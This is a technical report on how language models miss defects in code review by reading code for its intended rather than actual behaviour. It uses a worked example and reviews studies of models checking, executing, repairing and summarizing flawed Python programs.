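# Reading code for its intent as a cause of missed defects in language-model code review and fault localization

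## What it takes to miss a defect in code

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it is added to the version people use. The reviewer looks for defects, or bugs, which are places where the program does something other than what its author intended. A computer carries out the text of a program literally, so one wrong character can change the result. Debugging happens after someone has seen the program go wrong. It usually begins with fault localization, which means identifying the place in the code that causes the failure. Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues (2026) note in *Causality-Based Fault Localization* that finding this place is often harder than fixing it.

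Language models now do a good deal of code review. GitHub gives the same proposed change to several AI reviewers and combines their findings, and its trials of two versions of the service covered 1.4 million proposed changes (Help Net Security, *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*, 2026). Anthropic runs its own review system on nearly every change its engineers propose but leaves approval to a person (NDTV, *Anthropic Launches AI-Powered Code Review To Enhance Pull Request Quality*).

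A model that reviews a flawed program may miss the defect because it reports what the author evidently wanted the program to do, not what the program does. A reviewer can also miss a defect for other reasons. Telling these causes apart requires a worked example and some definitions.

### One wrong character

The function below, in the programming language Python, takes a list of numbers and should return how many of them are positive.

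```
def count_positive(numbers):
    """Count the positive elements."""
    count = 0
    for x in numbers:
        if x >= 0:
            count = count + 1
    return count
```

The sign `>=` means "greater than or equal to", so the function counts every number that is zero or more. Its author meant `x > 0`. On the list [0, 3, -1], 0 and 3 pass the comparison and -1 does not, so the function returns 2 instead of 1, the number of positive elements. The mistake comes from a Java teaching example in Ammann and Offutt's *Introduction to Software Testing*, which uses the same comparison even though its comment describes it as counting positive elements.

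Let S(x) be the intended behaviour of a program on an input x, and C(x) its actual behaviour. Here x stands for the whole list, not for a single number as in the code. For `count_positive` on [0, 3, -1], S(x) is 1 and C(x) is 2. An input on which the two differ is called an error-revealing input. Many lists are not error-revealing. On [3, -1], for example, both values are 1. For this function, C(x) always equals S(x) plus the number of zeros in the list, so the error-revealing inputs are exactly the lists that contain a zero, and a tester who tries only lists without one will see only correct answers.

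Praphamontripong (2026), in *Faults, Errors, Failures*, distinguishes three things that people call a "bug". A fault is a defect in the program's text, here the `>=`. An error is a wrong internal state that the fault produces, here a count of 1 after the function has processed the number 0. A failure is wrong external behaviour, here the returned 2. For anyone to observe a failure, the run must reach the fault, the fault must corrupt the state, the corruption must carry through to the result, and somebody must look at the part of the result that is wrong. An empty list never reaches the comparison, and [3, -1] reaches it without corrupting the state. Praphamontripong (2025), in *Activity*, asks students whether any input corrupts this function's state but still gives the right answer. None does, because the count never goes down. Other faults do allow this. A function that should count zeros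 but skips the first entry of the list is in a wrong state from the start, yet it still answers correctly on [4, 6, 0].

These labels apply only once somebody has settled what the program is meant to do. In a lecture at the University of Waterloo, students must describe the desired behaviour before they may call anything a failure. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, judge correctness only against this ideal behaviour, which they call the "specification", and warn that written requirements may well differ from it. In this report, "specification" means a statement of the intended behaviour, in prose, examples or tests, and it can be vague or wrong. The comment in `count_positive` is a slightly vague specification.

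Reading code for intent means reporting its intended behaviour as its actual behaviour. For example, a reader doing this would say that `count_positive` returns 1 on `[0, 3, -1]` because the list contains one positive number, even if the code returns something else.

Reading code for its intent saves work and gives the right answer wherever C(x) equals S(x). Soloway and Ehrlich, in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, propose that expert programmers know many "plans", generic program fragments for stereotyped sequences of actions, along with conventions about how plans fit into programs. Someone with that knowledge sees a counter, a loop and a comparison, and recognises "count the items that satisfy a condition" without stepping through the code. This shortcut fails only on flawed code, which is the code a reviewer is trying to find.

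Beginners have a cruder version of the habit. Pea (1986), in *Language-independent conceptual "bugs" in novice programming*, traces several of their mistakes to one "superbug", the default assumption that a hidden mind in the programming language can interpret what the programmer meant. A language model could give the same wrong answers without any such belief, because names and comments usually describe the code accurately. For cases where they mislead, *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) uses the terms "cue-consistent" and "execution-consistent". The answer 1 is cue-consistent, since it follows the name and the comment, and the answer 2 is execution-consistent.

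### What the tasks ask

Researchers put several kinds of question to models about flawed code, and reading for intent does not do the same damage in each.

| Task | Question about `count_positive` | Answer true to the code | Answer of a reader for intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution prediction | What does it return on [0, 3, -1]? | 2 | 1 |
| Correctness checking | Does it return the number of elements greater than zero? | No | Yes |
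| Summarization | What does it do? | Counts the elements that are zero or more | Counts the positive elements |
| Fault localization | It returned 2 where a test expected 1. Which line is to blame? | `if x >= 0:` | Some other line, or none |
| Repair | Correct it so that it counts only positive elements. | Change `>=` to `>` | Quite possibly the same |

Execution prediction is the task of stating a program's output on a given input without running it. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) uses a version in which the model receives a function and an unfinished assertion (a line of code that equates the function's output on some input with a value) and has to supply the value. The task is the most direct way to detect a model that reads code for its intent, because the question concerns only C(x) and can be answered without knowing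 what the function is for.

Correctness checking means judging whether a program meets its specification. *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (2024) applies this task to counterfeit programs, which are model-written programs that are incorrect but pass weak correctness checks. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) treats code review as correctness checking, for cases where the reviewer has a description of what the code should do but no tests and no reference version to compare it with. In everyday review, the reviewer may also have to work out the code's purpose from the change itself.

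The wrong summary looks like the most harmless of the wrong answers in the table. "Counts the positive elements" repeats what the comment says, and most people who asked for a summary would accept it. Anyone who then relies on the summary instead of the code will be wrong about what the code does.

Fault localization starts from a known failure, so the failing test supplies both the expected value, 1, and the returned value, 2. *Efficient Black-Box Fault Localization for System-Level Test Code Using Large Language Models* (2025) gives the model an error message and the faulty code, which in that study is the test code itself, and asks it to rank functions, blocks or lines by suspicion. Even when given the returned value, a model that reads for intent can miss the defect. If the comparison seems to mean "is positive", it can't explain the extra count, so the model ranks the loop or the test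 as more suspicious.

Older automatic methods locate faults without reading the code. Navaratnarajah and colleagues explain that spectrum-based localization ranks pieces of code by how strongly running them correlates with test failure. This doesn't help with `count_positive`, because the failing list [0, 3, -1] and the passing list [3, -1] both run every line. Mutation-based localization makes small changes to the code and reruns the tests. Replacing `>=` with `>` makes the failing test pass and leaves the other passing, so the method marks the comparison as suspect.

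Unlike the other tasks, repair can succeed without the model working out what the existing code does. A model that can write a correct `count_positive` from the name alone can simply replace the faulty version. A correct repair is therefore weak evidence that the model saw the fault.

### A model of the missed defect

A defect shows on x when C(x) differs from S(x). The reviewer, whether a person or a language model, knows neither value for certain and has only an estimate Ĉ(x) of what the program does and an estimate Ŝ(x) of what it should do. Suppose the reviewer reports a defect whenever the two estimates differ on any input considered. The reviewer then misses a defect, accepting a flawed program or a flaw in it as correct, only if Ĉ(x) equals Ŝ(x) on every input considered.

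Reading for intent is one way to miss the defect in `count_positive`. The reviewer correctly works out that the function should return 1 on [0, 3, -1], then reads the code as if it did return 1. The reviewer has used S(x) in place of Ĉ(x), and so compares 1 with 1 and finds no discrepancy.

The replacement can also go the other way. A careful reviewer traces the code and gets 2, sees that `>=` looks deliberate, and concludes that the author must have wanted zeros in the count. C(x) has now replaced Ŝ(x), so the reviewer compares 2 with 2 and finds no defect. A model that writes tests from faulty code can make the same substitution by recording the faulty output as the expected one.

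A reviewer who estimates both values perfectly can still miss the defect by considering only lists such as [3, -1] and [5, 8]. Neither list is an error-revealing input, so the two values agree for both.

All these reviewers approve the same bad code, so the approval alone does not show which mistake each one made. Asking them for the output on [0, 3, -1] gives more information. The reviewer who read for intent answers 1. The reviewer who took the code as its own specification and the one who had not thought of zeros both answer 2, but the first defends that output and the second may well then notice the defect.

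The opposite of a miss is a false alarm, in which the reviewer reports correct code as defective. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls misses and false alarms the classic mistakes of decision theory. Help Net Security describes an example from GitHub in which an AI reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing, although a separate file showed that the app already handled missing products. The reviewer had seen only part of the program, so its estimate of C(x) was wrong. The other estimate can also be wrong. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) raises the possibility that an AI reviewer might flag secure in-house cryptography merely because it does not look like the open-source code in the training data.

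Reading for intent does not cause false alarms of the GitHub kind. On correct code S(x) and C(x) are equal, so a reviewer who substitutes one for the other still gets the right value. Training a model to trace code instead of reading for intent could therefore make it worse on correct code, if its tracing were unreliable.

Telling the reviewer to ignore the intention and look only at the code would not help either, because the reviewer would trace `count_positive` to 2 and have nothing to compare it with. The function correctly counts numbers that are zero or more, and its comparison is a defect only because someone wanted something else. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the general difficulty of telling desired from incorrect behaviour for a given input. A test includes a test oracle, the part that states the expected result. A reviewer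 with no test needs a substitute, and often the best one available is the same name and comment that can mislead someone reading for intent. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* similarly concludes that models need such cues to infer the intention, and as a remedy it proposes checking for places where cues and execution disagree.

A reviewer doesn't always need both values. Barr and colleagues count a crash as an obvious fault that anyone can recognise without a specification. S(x) also doesn't always have to be exact. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, drawing on work by Elaine Weyuker, points out that a tester can reject 7,000,000 as the product of 1.465732 and 2.74312 without doing the multiplication. Anyone could likewise reject a count of 5 from a list of three numbers. But a count of 2 from [0, 3, -1] passes every rough check like these, so a reviewer needs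 the exact intention to judge it.

### What would show causation

A model that gives cue-consistent answers and also misses defects might not be missing them because it reads for intent. Navaratnarajah and colleagues informally define a cause as a minimal set of conditions that would alter the outcome if they changed. This definition applies to reviewers as well as to faults. To show that reading for intent causes misses, an experimenter has to show that the model reads this way, that it does so where it misses defects, and that the misses change when the habit changes.

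The evidence that models read code for its intent is that their wrong predictions match the intended output more often than chance. The chance rate depends on which outputs are possible and how the mistakes are distributed among them. Suppose a function counts elements of [0, 3, -1], so the result can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The intended count is 1, but the defective code returns 2, which is therefore the correct prediction. If a model's mistakes were spread evenly over the other three values, a third of them would match the intended output. If they were all off by one, equally often in either direction, half would. If a function returns only true or false, every wrong prediction on an error-revealing input matches the intended output, so the match is not evidence that the model read for intent.

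The next requirement is that the model misses defects in the same programs whose output it mispredicts. Averages over a whole collection of programs cannot show this. Suppose a model mispredicts the output of 30 out of 100 flawed programs and accepts 30 of the 100 as correct. If the two kinds of mistake were unrelated, about 9 programs would fall in both groups. An overlap of 25 would be striking but not conclusive, because difficult programs are harder both to trace and to judge, and that alone would push the overlap above 9. The evidence would be much stronger if misses were associated with predictions that match the intended output but not with other wrong predictions.

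The most direct evidence comes from intervention. An experimenter can change the cues to intent, for instance by renaming `count_positive` to `f` and deleting the comment, and see whether the model now finds the defect. These changes don't affect the program's behaviour, but they may remove the reviewer's only source for S(x), so the experimenter has to state the purpose separately and keep that statement fixed. Renaming the function `count_nonnegative` would go further by suggesting that `>=` is right. The experimenter can instead force a trace by requiring the model to write down the value of `count` after each number before it gives a verdict. Because a trace adds text as well as accuracy, the fair comparison is with a model that writes about as much without tracing.

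An intervention that changes nothing is harder to interpret. Navaratnarajah and colleagues discuss over-determination, where several faults are each enough to cause a failure, and pre-emption, where one fault causes the failure before another can. Both can also occur in code review. If a model reads for intent and also misunderstands the specification, fixing either problem alone may leave the defect undetected. If it never considers a list with a zero, the way it reads the comparison does not affect the result.

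### Rival causes

*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) gives hard calculations, such as products of large numbers and logarithms, as the main limit on a model's ability to simulate a run. Such tracing errors are the obvious alternative explanation for missed defects, but a poor one, because nothing biases them toward the intended output. If a model tracing `count_positive` on [0, 3, -1] wrongly gets 3, the result still differs from the intended 1, so the model rejects the function, though for the wrong reason. On correct code, the same sort of error produces a false alarm. A model whose main problem is bad tracing should therefore raise many false alarms, whereas one that reads for intent should mostly miss defects.

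A reviewer who misreads the specification gets Ŝ(x), the expected output, wrong. Some mathematicians, especially in the French tradition, count zero as positive, and a reviewer who understood the comment that way would expect 2 and find 2. This is easy to confuse with taking the code as its own specification. Asking for the expected output before the reviewer has seen any code distinguishes the two, because a reviewer who misread the specification will still answer 2. In both cases the model predicts the execution correctly, whereas a model that reads the code for its intent does not.

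A reviewer may also notice a flaw and excuse it. Here both estimates are right and the reviewer has seen that zeros slip into the count, but still approves the code, perhaps because the flaw seems too minor to mention. The assumption that every disagreement leads to a report has failed. A review system can similarly lose a bug even when the code was read correctly. In the cheapest version of GitHub's service, Help Net Security reports, reviewers vote on findings, and a bug that only one of them spots can fall below the threshold. Better tracing would not prevent such misses, which should show up as answers that describe the flaw correctly and then approve the code.

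Program length is the last rival explanation, and the hardest to separate from the others. `count_positive` has seven lines, while a real change may run to thousands, and *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* recommends that a person take over when a change exceeds what the model can reliably retrieve. Past that point, a model may miss the comparison because it failed to retrieve that part of the code. An experimenter can rule this out by using short functions or by comparing flawed programs of equal length. But a rise in misses with length would fit either explanation, because length may also lead a model to read for intent. A longer program has more steps to trace, which gives the model more reason to rely on the names.

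## Checking and executing the same incorrect programs

Testing the idea directly requires flawed programs that the same models both judge and execute. Alex Gu and colleagues assembled such a collection for *The Counterfeit Conundrum*. Most of the models they tested tended to accept the flawed programs as correct. When asked for a program's output, the models often gave the output that a correct program would have returned. The models may have missed the defects because they read the code for its intent, but the study does not test this explanation directly.

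### Where the programs came from

Gu and colleagues collected wrong programs written by models rather than planting bugs. They had openly available CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder models write up to 200 answers to each of several hundred Python problems, and kept wrong answers that were not hopeless. One problem asks for the second-smallest number in a list, or `None` if there isn't one. A counterfeit answer sorts the list and returns the second entry. This works on [2, 1, 3], but on [1, 1] it returns 1 instead of `None`.

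The test for "not hopeless" depended on the source of the problem.

| Dataset | Problems | Incorrect answers that counted as counterfeits |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 fairly simple tasks | Those that passed at least 10% of the tests in EvalPlus, an enlarged test suite |
| LeetCode | 130 job-interview tasks | Those that ran to the end in time and gave a wrong answer |
| ODEX | 479 tasks that call on many Python libraries | Those that were valid Python and under 500 characters long |

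These are loose filters, and the researchers say a person could easily spot many of the counterfeits. For each problem they took five correct programs and five counterfeits, discarding problems with too few of either. This gave 12 balanced sets of 360 to 1,190 programs, each drawn from one dataset and one model. Some labels are debatable because HumanEval's specifications can be vague about unusual inputs.

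For correctness checking, the models saw each program with its specification, which often included example inputs and their correct outputs. For execution prediction, the researchers removed the specification so that the models had to work from the code. The researchers also excluded programs that were long or needed difficult arithmetic, so hard calculations probably did not cause most of the wrong predictions.

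For execution prediction, the models were instructed to give the output of the code as written, even if the function was incorrect. For the open models, the HumanEval prompt also included a worked example in which a function named `add_one` adds 2, so the correct output for an input of 17 is 19. If these models still read for intent, they did so despite a fairly clear warning.

Removing the specification did not completely hide what the programs were meant to do, because the functions kept their names and at least some kept their comments. HumanEval and LeetCode problems are also public, so a model may have been trained on correct solutions to them.

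### Verdicts on correctness

On the HumanEval and ODEX programs, CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. All three did much better on correct programs than on counterfeits, so most of their mistakes were missed defects. For example, a model that approved 80 of every 100 correct programs and 60 of every 100 counterfeits would be right about 80 of the first group and 40 of the second, or 60% overall.

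GPT-4 scored about 80% and did not lean towards approval, so it must have accepted roughly a fifth of the counterfeits and rejected roughly a fifth of the correct programs.

The three weaker models had many more misses than false alarms, which roughly fits the pattern expected of reading for intent. But a model that understands very little and approves anything that looks normal would also fit this pattern. GPT-4's errors were split evenly between misses and false alarms, which suggests that many of them had other causes.

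GPT-4 was also more likely to accept a counterfeit that passed more of the EvalPlus tests. Fewer of the tests reveal the error in such a program, and GPT-4 may not have considered an input that does. Most of the other models were about as likely to accept a program that failed most of its tests as one that failed a few.

The study makes it unlikely that models approve their own work because it looks familiar. The models did no worse on counterfeits they had written themselves than on those written by other models.

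### Predictions of the output

For execution prediction, Gu and colleagues reused the HumanEval and LeetCode programs but left out ODEX because many of its programs modify files. A counterfeit still passes some tests, so they divided the questions into three groups: correct programs, counterfeits on inputs where the output is right, and counterfeits on inputs where the output is wrong.

A model that always gave the intended output without tracing the code would be right on every input in the first two groups and wrong on every input in the last, the error-revealing group. The real models were also much less accurate on that group than on the other two. GPT-4 was far more accurate overall but showed the same drop.

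The drop alone doesn't prove that the models read for intent. Programs tend to fail on awkward inputs, such as an empty list or a repeated number, and these may be harder to trace in any program. A fair comparison would test the models on a counterfeit and a correct program for the same problem, with the same input. The researchers had the material for this but compared averages over the three groups instead.

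They also counted how often a model's wrong prediction on an error-revealing input matched the correct program's output. This happened frequently for every model except GPT-4, and in some settings the models gave the intended output more often than the incorrect program's actual output. GPT-4's wrong predictions matched the correct program's output less often, but still in a sizable number of cases.

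### GPT-4 and a condition that is plainly true

The most striking case is a function that should report whether every bracket in a string has a partner. It begins as follows.

```
def correct_bracketing(brackets):
    if ")" in brackets:
        return False
    # the rest counts opening and closing brackets
```

A bug in the first two lines makes the function return `False` for any string that contains a closing bracket, before the counting starts. Among strings of brackets, only the empty string returns `True`. The error-revealing inputs are therefore strings that contain brackets, all properly paired. The simplest is `'()'`, for which the function should return `True` but returns `False`.

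GPT-4 worked through the code in writing before it answered. It correctly noted that `'()'` contains a closing bracket, but then claimed that the function does not return `False` at this point because the closing bracket comes "only after" the opening one. The code does not check the order of the brackets. A sensible bracket checker would check it, and GPT-4 seems to have executed the line that such a checker would contain.

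Because the function returns only `True` or `False`, the wrong answer alone is weak evidence that the model read the code for its intent. The explanation is better evidence, since merely losing its place would not explain why the model invented a reason to discount a true condition.

A second example is more informative because its output is a list. The function `sort_even` should sort a list's entries at even-numbered positions and leave the rest where they are. The counterfeit pairs the even-position entries with the odd-position ones and drops the last entry whenever the list has an odd length, so it returns [1, 2] for [1, 2, 3]. GPT-4 correctly stated that the pairing stops when the shorter group runs out, but then answered [1, 2, 3], the intended output.

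The researchers say that in another function, GPT-4 used the comments as a shortcut instead of following the code. They chose all these examples by hand, so the examples show that the mistake happens but not how often.

### How often would the answers match by accident?

Functions that return true or false can produce many matches with the intended output by chance. Suppose 40 of 100 error-revealing cases involve such functions and a model guesses on all 40. It will get about 20 right and give the intended output on the other 20. Even if its mistakes on the remaining 60 cases never match the intended output, about a fifth of all its predictions will, without the model using any information about what the functions were for. The outputs in *The Counterfeit Conundrum* were mostly whole numbers, strings, lists and truth values. The paper does not separate its results by type or give a chance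 rate.

The finding that models sometimes give the intended output more often than the actual one is more robust, because guessing is a poor explanation for it. On a true-or-false function, guessing produces the two about equally often. On a function that returns a number or a list, a guess will rarely match either, and even a little successful tracing should make the actual output more common.

A model that favours one answer could appear to be reading code for its intent. `correct_bracketing` goes wrong only by returning `False` when it should return `True`, so a model that always answered `True` would give the same answers in those cases as one that reads for intent. Testing the model on correct programs that return `False` would reveal this bias. The check is easy, and anyone who repeats the study should include it.

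A predicted number or list can also match the correct program's output by accident, through an error in tracing. One counterfeit repeatedly divides 27 by 3 and ends at 1, but GPT-4 stopped at 3, which was the correct program's output. It may have been drawn to that answer, or it may have miscounted the divisions.

A function called `intersperse` raises the same doubt. Given the numbers 5, 6, 3 and 2, it should put an 8 between neighboring numbers, but the faulty version also repeats the 6 and the 3. GPT-4 described each step correctly but dropped the repeated 6 when it wrote down the list. Gu and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the intended output influenced this error. A model that handles repeated items poorly would make the same mistake.

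I therefore think the pattern is good evidence that the weaker models sometimes read the code for its intent, but I wouldn't rely on it to estimate how often they did.

### What the models wrote when they approved a counterfeit

The written reasoning behind the missed defects is more mixed. Gu and colleagues read a number of wrong verdicts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found several different failures, but they do not say how common each was.

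GPT-3.5 approved a program that should check whether every `<` in a string has a corresponding `>`. The program only compares the number of each, so it accepts `><`, in which the closing bracket comes first. GPT-3.5 described the code accurately but misunderstood the specification, treating equal numbers as proof that every bracket had a partner. Yet when the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to write the function itself, it took into account that the closing bracket must come after the opening one.

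GPT-4 approved a program that looks for consonants but recognises only lowercase letters. It noted that uppercase letters might produce wrong results but assumed this was not a concern, although one of the examples in the specification shows that it was.

The paper also lists `largest_divisor` among the excused flaws, but this case is less clear because the model excused a minor flaw and missed the serious one. The function should return the largest number below n that divides n evenly. Its loop stops at 2, so for any prime, such as 7, it returns nothing instead of 1. The model flagged n = 0 and n = 1, dismissed them as unimportant, and judged the program correct for every integer above 1.

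Two other cases look much more like reading for intent. One LeetCode problem uses a grid to describe a tournament, where `grid[i][j] == 1` means that team i is stronger than team j, and asks for the team that no other team beats. The counterfeit rules out a team when `grid[team][opponent] == 1`, meaning that the team is stronger than some other team. If there are only two teams and team 0 is stronger, the program names team 1 champion. The model approved the program and wrote that it checks whether any other team is stronger than the current one, which is what the problem asked for but not what the code does.

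The other case is a program that should find the largest number of jumps needed to cross a list. It keeps promising positions in a store, but it adds a position only after it has found an earlier one there. Because the store starts empty, nothing is ever added, and the program returns -1 for every permitted input. The model gave a fluent account of how the store helps find the best route.

In both cases a false description of the code leads to a false verdict, the order that the causal claim requires. But the prompt included the specification, and a model can paraphrase a specification without forming any view of what the code does. Asking the same model for the program's output on one of the examples would have helped show whether it had misread the code.

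GPT-4 approved an incorrect version of a function called `punishmentNumber`, which is meant to find numbers whose squares can be split into pieces that add up to the original number. The number 36 qualifies because its square is 1296 and 1 + 29 + 6 = 36. The incorrect version stops once the pieces add up to the target, even if digits are left over. It therefore accepts 37, whose square is 1369, because 1 + 36 = 37, and ignores the 9. The approval alone doesn't show why GPT-4 missed the bug. It may have read the check as requiring all the digits, or it may never have considered a case with digits left over.

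### Do the misses and the wrong predictions coincide?

The execution questions used programs from the correctness sets, so the data would allow a program-by-program comparison. But *The Counterfeit Conundrum* reports only separate averages for the two tasks. These averages show only that models prone to one mistake are also prone to the other.

The closest thing to a program-level analysis is a comparison by problem difficulty. The researchers rated each problem by how often a model solved it from scratch, then tested whether the model did better at the other tasks on easier problems. It was modestly more accurate at predicting execution on easier problems, but its accuracy at checking correctness hardly changed.

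This weakens one rival explanation, that some programs are hard and therefore produce both kinds of mistake. It also counts slightly against the causal claim, because if wrong predictions led to wrong verdicts, whatever improved the predictions should have improved the verdicts too. However, the effect on prediction was small and might have been too weak to show up in the verdicts.

The researchers tested models differently on the two tasks, which makes the averages harder to compare. For correctness checking, each model reasoned in writing, and the researchers took a majority vote over ten attempts. For execution prediction, the open models answered without written reasoning, because the researchers had found it did not help. An open model might therefore have read for intent when predicting execution, where it had to answer at once, but traced the code properly when checking correctness,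 where it could write out its reasoning. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reasoned in writing on both tasks, but the researchers could afford to test them on only part of the data. The project page for *The Counterfeit Conundrum* therefore limits the main conclusions to open models.

### Repair without knowing what failed

In the third task, repair, Gu and colleagues gave the model the specification and a counterfeit, and told it only that the program failed a hidden test. The model had to explain the error and then write a corrected version. The researchers collected 50 attempts for each counterfeit and compared the success rate with the rate for writing a new program from the specification alone.

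Models usually did worse when they were shown the faulty program and asked to repair it than when they started fresh. Repair did best with DeepSeek-Coder 33B on HumanEval, where it beat a fresh start on 35 of 81 problems. In every other setting, repair did worse than a fresh start on a large majority of problems.

This result is surprising because a model can always ignore the faulty program and write another, so the faulty code must have influenced the new version. A general tendency to approve code can't explain the failure either, since the model had already been told that the program was wrong. A model that reads for intent would fail in this way, because even when it was told of a defect, every line would seem to do its job and it would leave the faulty one unchanged. But models also tend to copy from their prompts, and a model that copied the faulty code with small changes would fail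 in the same way without misreading anything.

### What has changed since 2024

Models have become much better at predicting program outputs. CRUXEval, a widely used benchmark, tests this skill on Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) cites scores of 46 to 81% for earlier models and 93 to 98% for recent reasoning models.

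These scores cannot settle whether models still read for intent, because CRUXEval's programs are arbitrary and have no purpose that could mislead a model. Gu and colleagues point out that their own programs, in contrast, were attempts to meet a specification. The high scores do show that newer models can trace short programs, so a model that gives the intended output for a short counterfeit today probably isn't doing so because it can't trace the code.

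Reasoning models still make some mistakes, and Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, examined what kind. They gave DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet 427 programs with 12 inputs each. The inputs included ordinary values, extreme ones and invalid ones that make the program raise an error. Accuracy ranged from 85 to 98%. The researchers then looked for the point at which each faulty chain of reasoning departed from the real execution, and sorted the errors into nine categories:

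- computation errors
- indexing errors
- control flow errors
- skipped statements
- misreported final outputs
- misread inputs
- misjudged built-in functions
- hallucination
- failure to verify or to follow the logic

A tool that supplied reliable intermediate results corrected 58% of the computation errors.

None of the nine error categories is named for assuming that code does what it was intended to do. This is only weak evidence that models no longer make that assumption, because Abdollahi and colleagues used the reference solutions from HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench, two sets of programming problems. On ordinary inputs, a reference solution does what its author intended. A model that inferred the output from the function's purpose, without tracing the code, would have been right, so the error analysis would not have included its answer.

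The categories also describe where the reasoning went wrong, but not why. GPT-4's mistakes from 2024 would fit into them easily. Its treatment of `correct_bracketing` looks like a control flow error, stopping the division of 27 too early looks like a computation error, and answering [1, 2, 3] after a correct account of `sort_even` looks like a misreported final output. Sorting the mistakes this way would hide that all three answers matched the intended output.

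Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison on incorrect programs with the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. The original programs might now be an unreliable test, because they have been public long enough to appear in training data. New counterfeits from current models would avoid that problem and might also be harder to recognise, although in 2024 stronger models' counterfeits were no harder to judge or execute than weaker models'.

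## Summaries of code whose behaviour has been changed

A counterfeit program can differ from a correct one in many places at once. A seeded fault, or mutation, gives a cleaner test because the experimenter changes a working program's behaviour with one small edit. In *Examining LLMs Ability to Summarize Code Through Mutation-Analysis*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) seeded faults to test whether a model's summary of a program changes when the program does. GPT-4's summaries reflected fewer than half of the changes. The newer GPT-5.2 did much better, though the researchers tested it only on short programs.

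Sontakke, Patwardhan and colleagues (2022), in *Code Summarization*, found that when edits drastically altered a program's logic, the summaries produced by models of that time did not change correspondingly. The models relied heavily on comments and names.

### How the test works

Khatib and colleagues start with a working program and ask the model to "Explain the following code snippet in plain English." They then insert one fault and send the altered program with the same request. They use a new session for each request so the model can't see its earlier answer, and they keep random variation in its wording as low as the settings allow.

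The seeded faults were of three kinds. A statement mutation removes, repeats or moves a line. A value mutation changes a constant or a parameter, such as 1 to 2. A decision mutation changes an arithmetic or logical operator. Changing `x > 0` to `x >= 0` in `count_positive` would be a decision mutation.

A person then compares the two summaries, and the model passes if that person can tell from them what changed in the code. A difference in wording alone is not enough. The researchers rejected automatic scores that count shared words because two accurate summaries may share few words. They also rejected having a model rebuild the program from its summary and testing the result, because the rebuilding could introduce new errors. Two of the researchers judged the first 324 cases separately and agreed on 96.6% of them.

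The model has to summarise the code without being told that the program has a bug. It is not asked for a verdict or an output, as it is in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*. It also has no separate specification to paraphrase, so any idea of the program's purpose has to come from the code or from what the model already knows. A model that describes the intended behaviour therefore does so unprompted, which makes this task the most direct measure of how a model reads code by default.

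### The usual algorithm instead of the altered one

One of the programs contains a function called `find`, part of a well-known method for tracking which items belong to the same group. Each item points to a parent, and the root, the item at the top of a group, points to itself. The function should follow the parents from any item to its root. After a decision mutation, it reads as follows:

```
def find(parent, i):
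    if parent[i] != i:
        return i
    return find(parent, parent[i])
```

The original has `==` where this version has `!=`. Suppose `parent` is [0, 0, 1], so item 2 points to item 1, item 1 points to item 0, and item 0 is the root. The function should return 0 for every item. The altered version returns 2 for item 2, because item 2 is not its own parent, and returns 1 for item 1 for the same reason. For item 0 it calls itself on item 0 repeatedly until Python stops it with an error.

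GPT-4 wrote that if `i` is not its own parent, the function calls itself until it finds the root. This describes the original code, but the altered code does the reverse. The summary covers the condition that changed, so lack of detail can't explain the mistake.

This example is weaker evidence because, as with a true-or-false function, any misreading of the condition would match the original. A fault in merge sort, a standard sorting method, is better evidence. The researchers deleted the line `j += 1`, which increments an index, and GPT-4 still claimed that the program increments the index, although the altered program had no such line there to misread. In another program, a table of stored items should grow when its size divided by its capacity exceeds 0.7. The researchers replaced the division with multiplication, so that a single stored item exceeds the limit, and GPT-4 still described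 a division.

Text inside the program can have the same effect as a misleading name. One function printed each customer's name and wallet balance after the label "Wallet: ". The researchers made it print the contents of the shopping cart but left the label unchanged, and GPT-4 reported that it prints wallet balances.

Research on program repair suggests a possible mechanism. *Assessing the Latent Automated Program Repair Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) hypothesizes that translating faulty code into another language, or into prose, and back again can remove bugs. Models favour probable output, and the frequent patterns in large collections of code are mostly free of bugs, so each translation should move an unusual program closer to the common version. Summarizing code is the first half of the round trip through prose. If the hypothesis is right, the same tendency would make summaries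 unreliable, because they could describe the common version instead of the code as written.

GPT-4 detected some of the changes instead of always describing the textbook version. When the researchers changed merge sort's test for whether a list has more than one element to "more than two", GPT-4 reported the new number. When they made the function split the list at a third of its length, GPT-4 called this a mistake and gave the correct divisor. But when they changed "more than one" to "less than one", which in the usual version of merge sort would leave every non-empty list unsorted, GPT-4 described the original test.

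### Size and kind of program

For the main experiment, the researchers wrote 12 Python programs with GPT-4's help and edited them by hand. They seeded 27 faults in each program, spread evenly over the three kinds and over the beginning, middle and end of the code, so each group of three programs had 81 faults.

| Programs | Share of faults that GPT-4's summaries reflected |
|---|---|
| A single function | 76.5% |
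| A single class (data bundled with the functions that use it) | 33.3% |
| Several classes | 28.4% |
| Several classes, with parts that run at the same time | 17.3% |

The programs GPT-4 failed on were also longer, with a median of 116 lines, compared with 60 for those it passed. The position of the fault had no significant effect, so GPT-4 does not seem to have overlooked the middle of the code. The kind of fault made no significant difference overall either. In the single-function programs, the success rate was between 74 and 78% for every kind, but in the single-class programs it was 48% for value faults, 33% for statement faults and 19% for decision faults.

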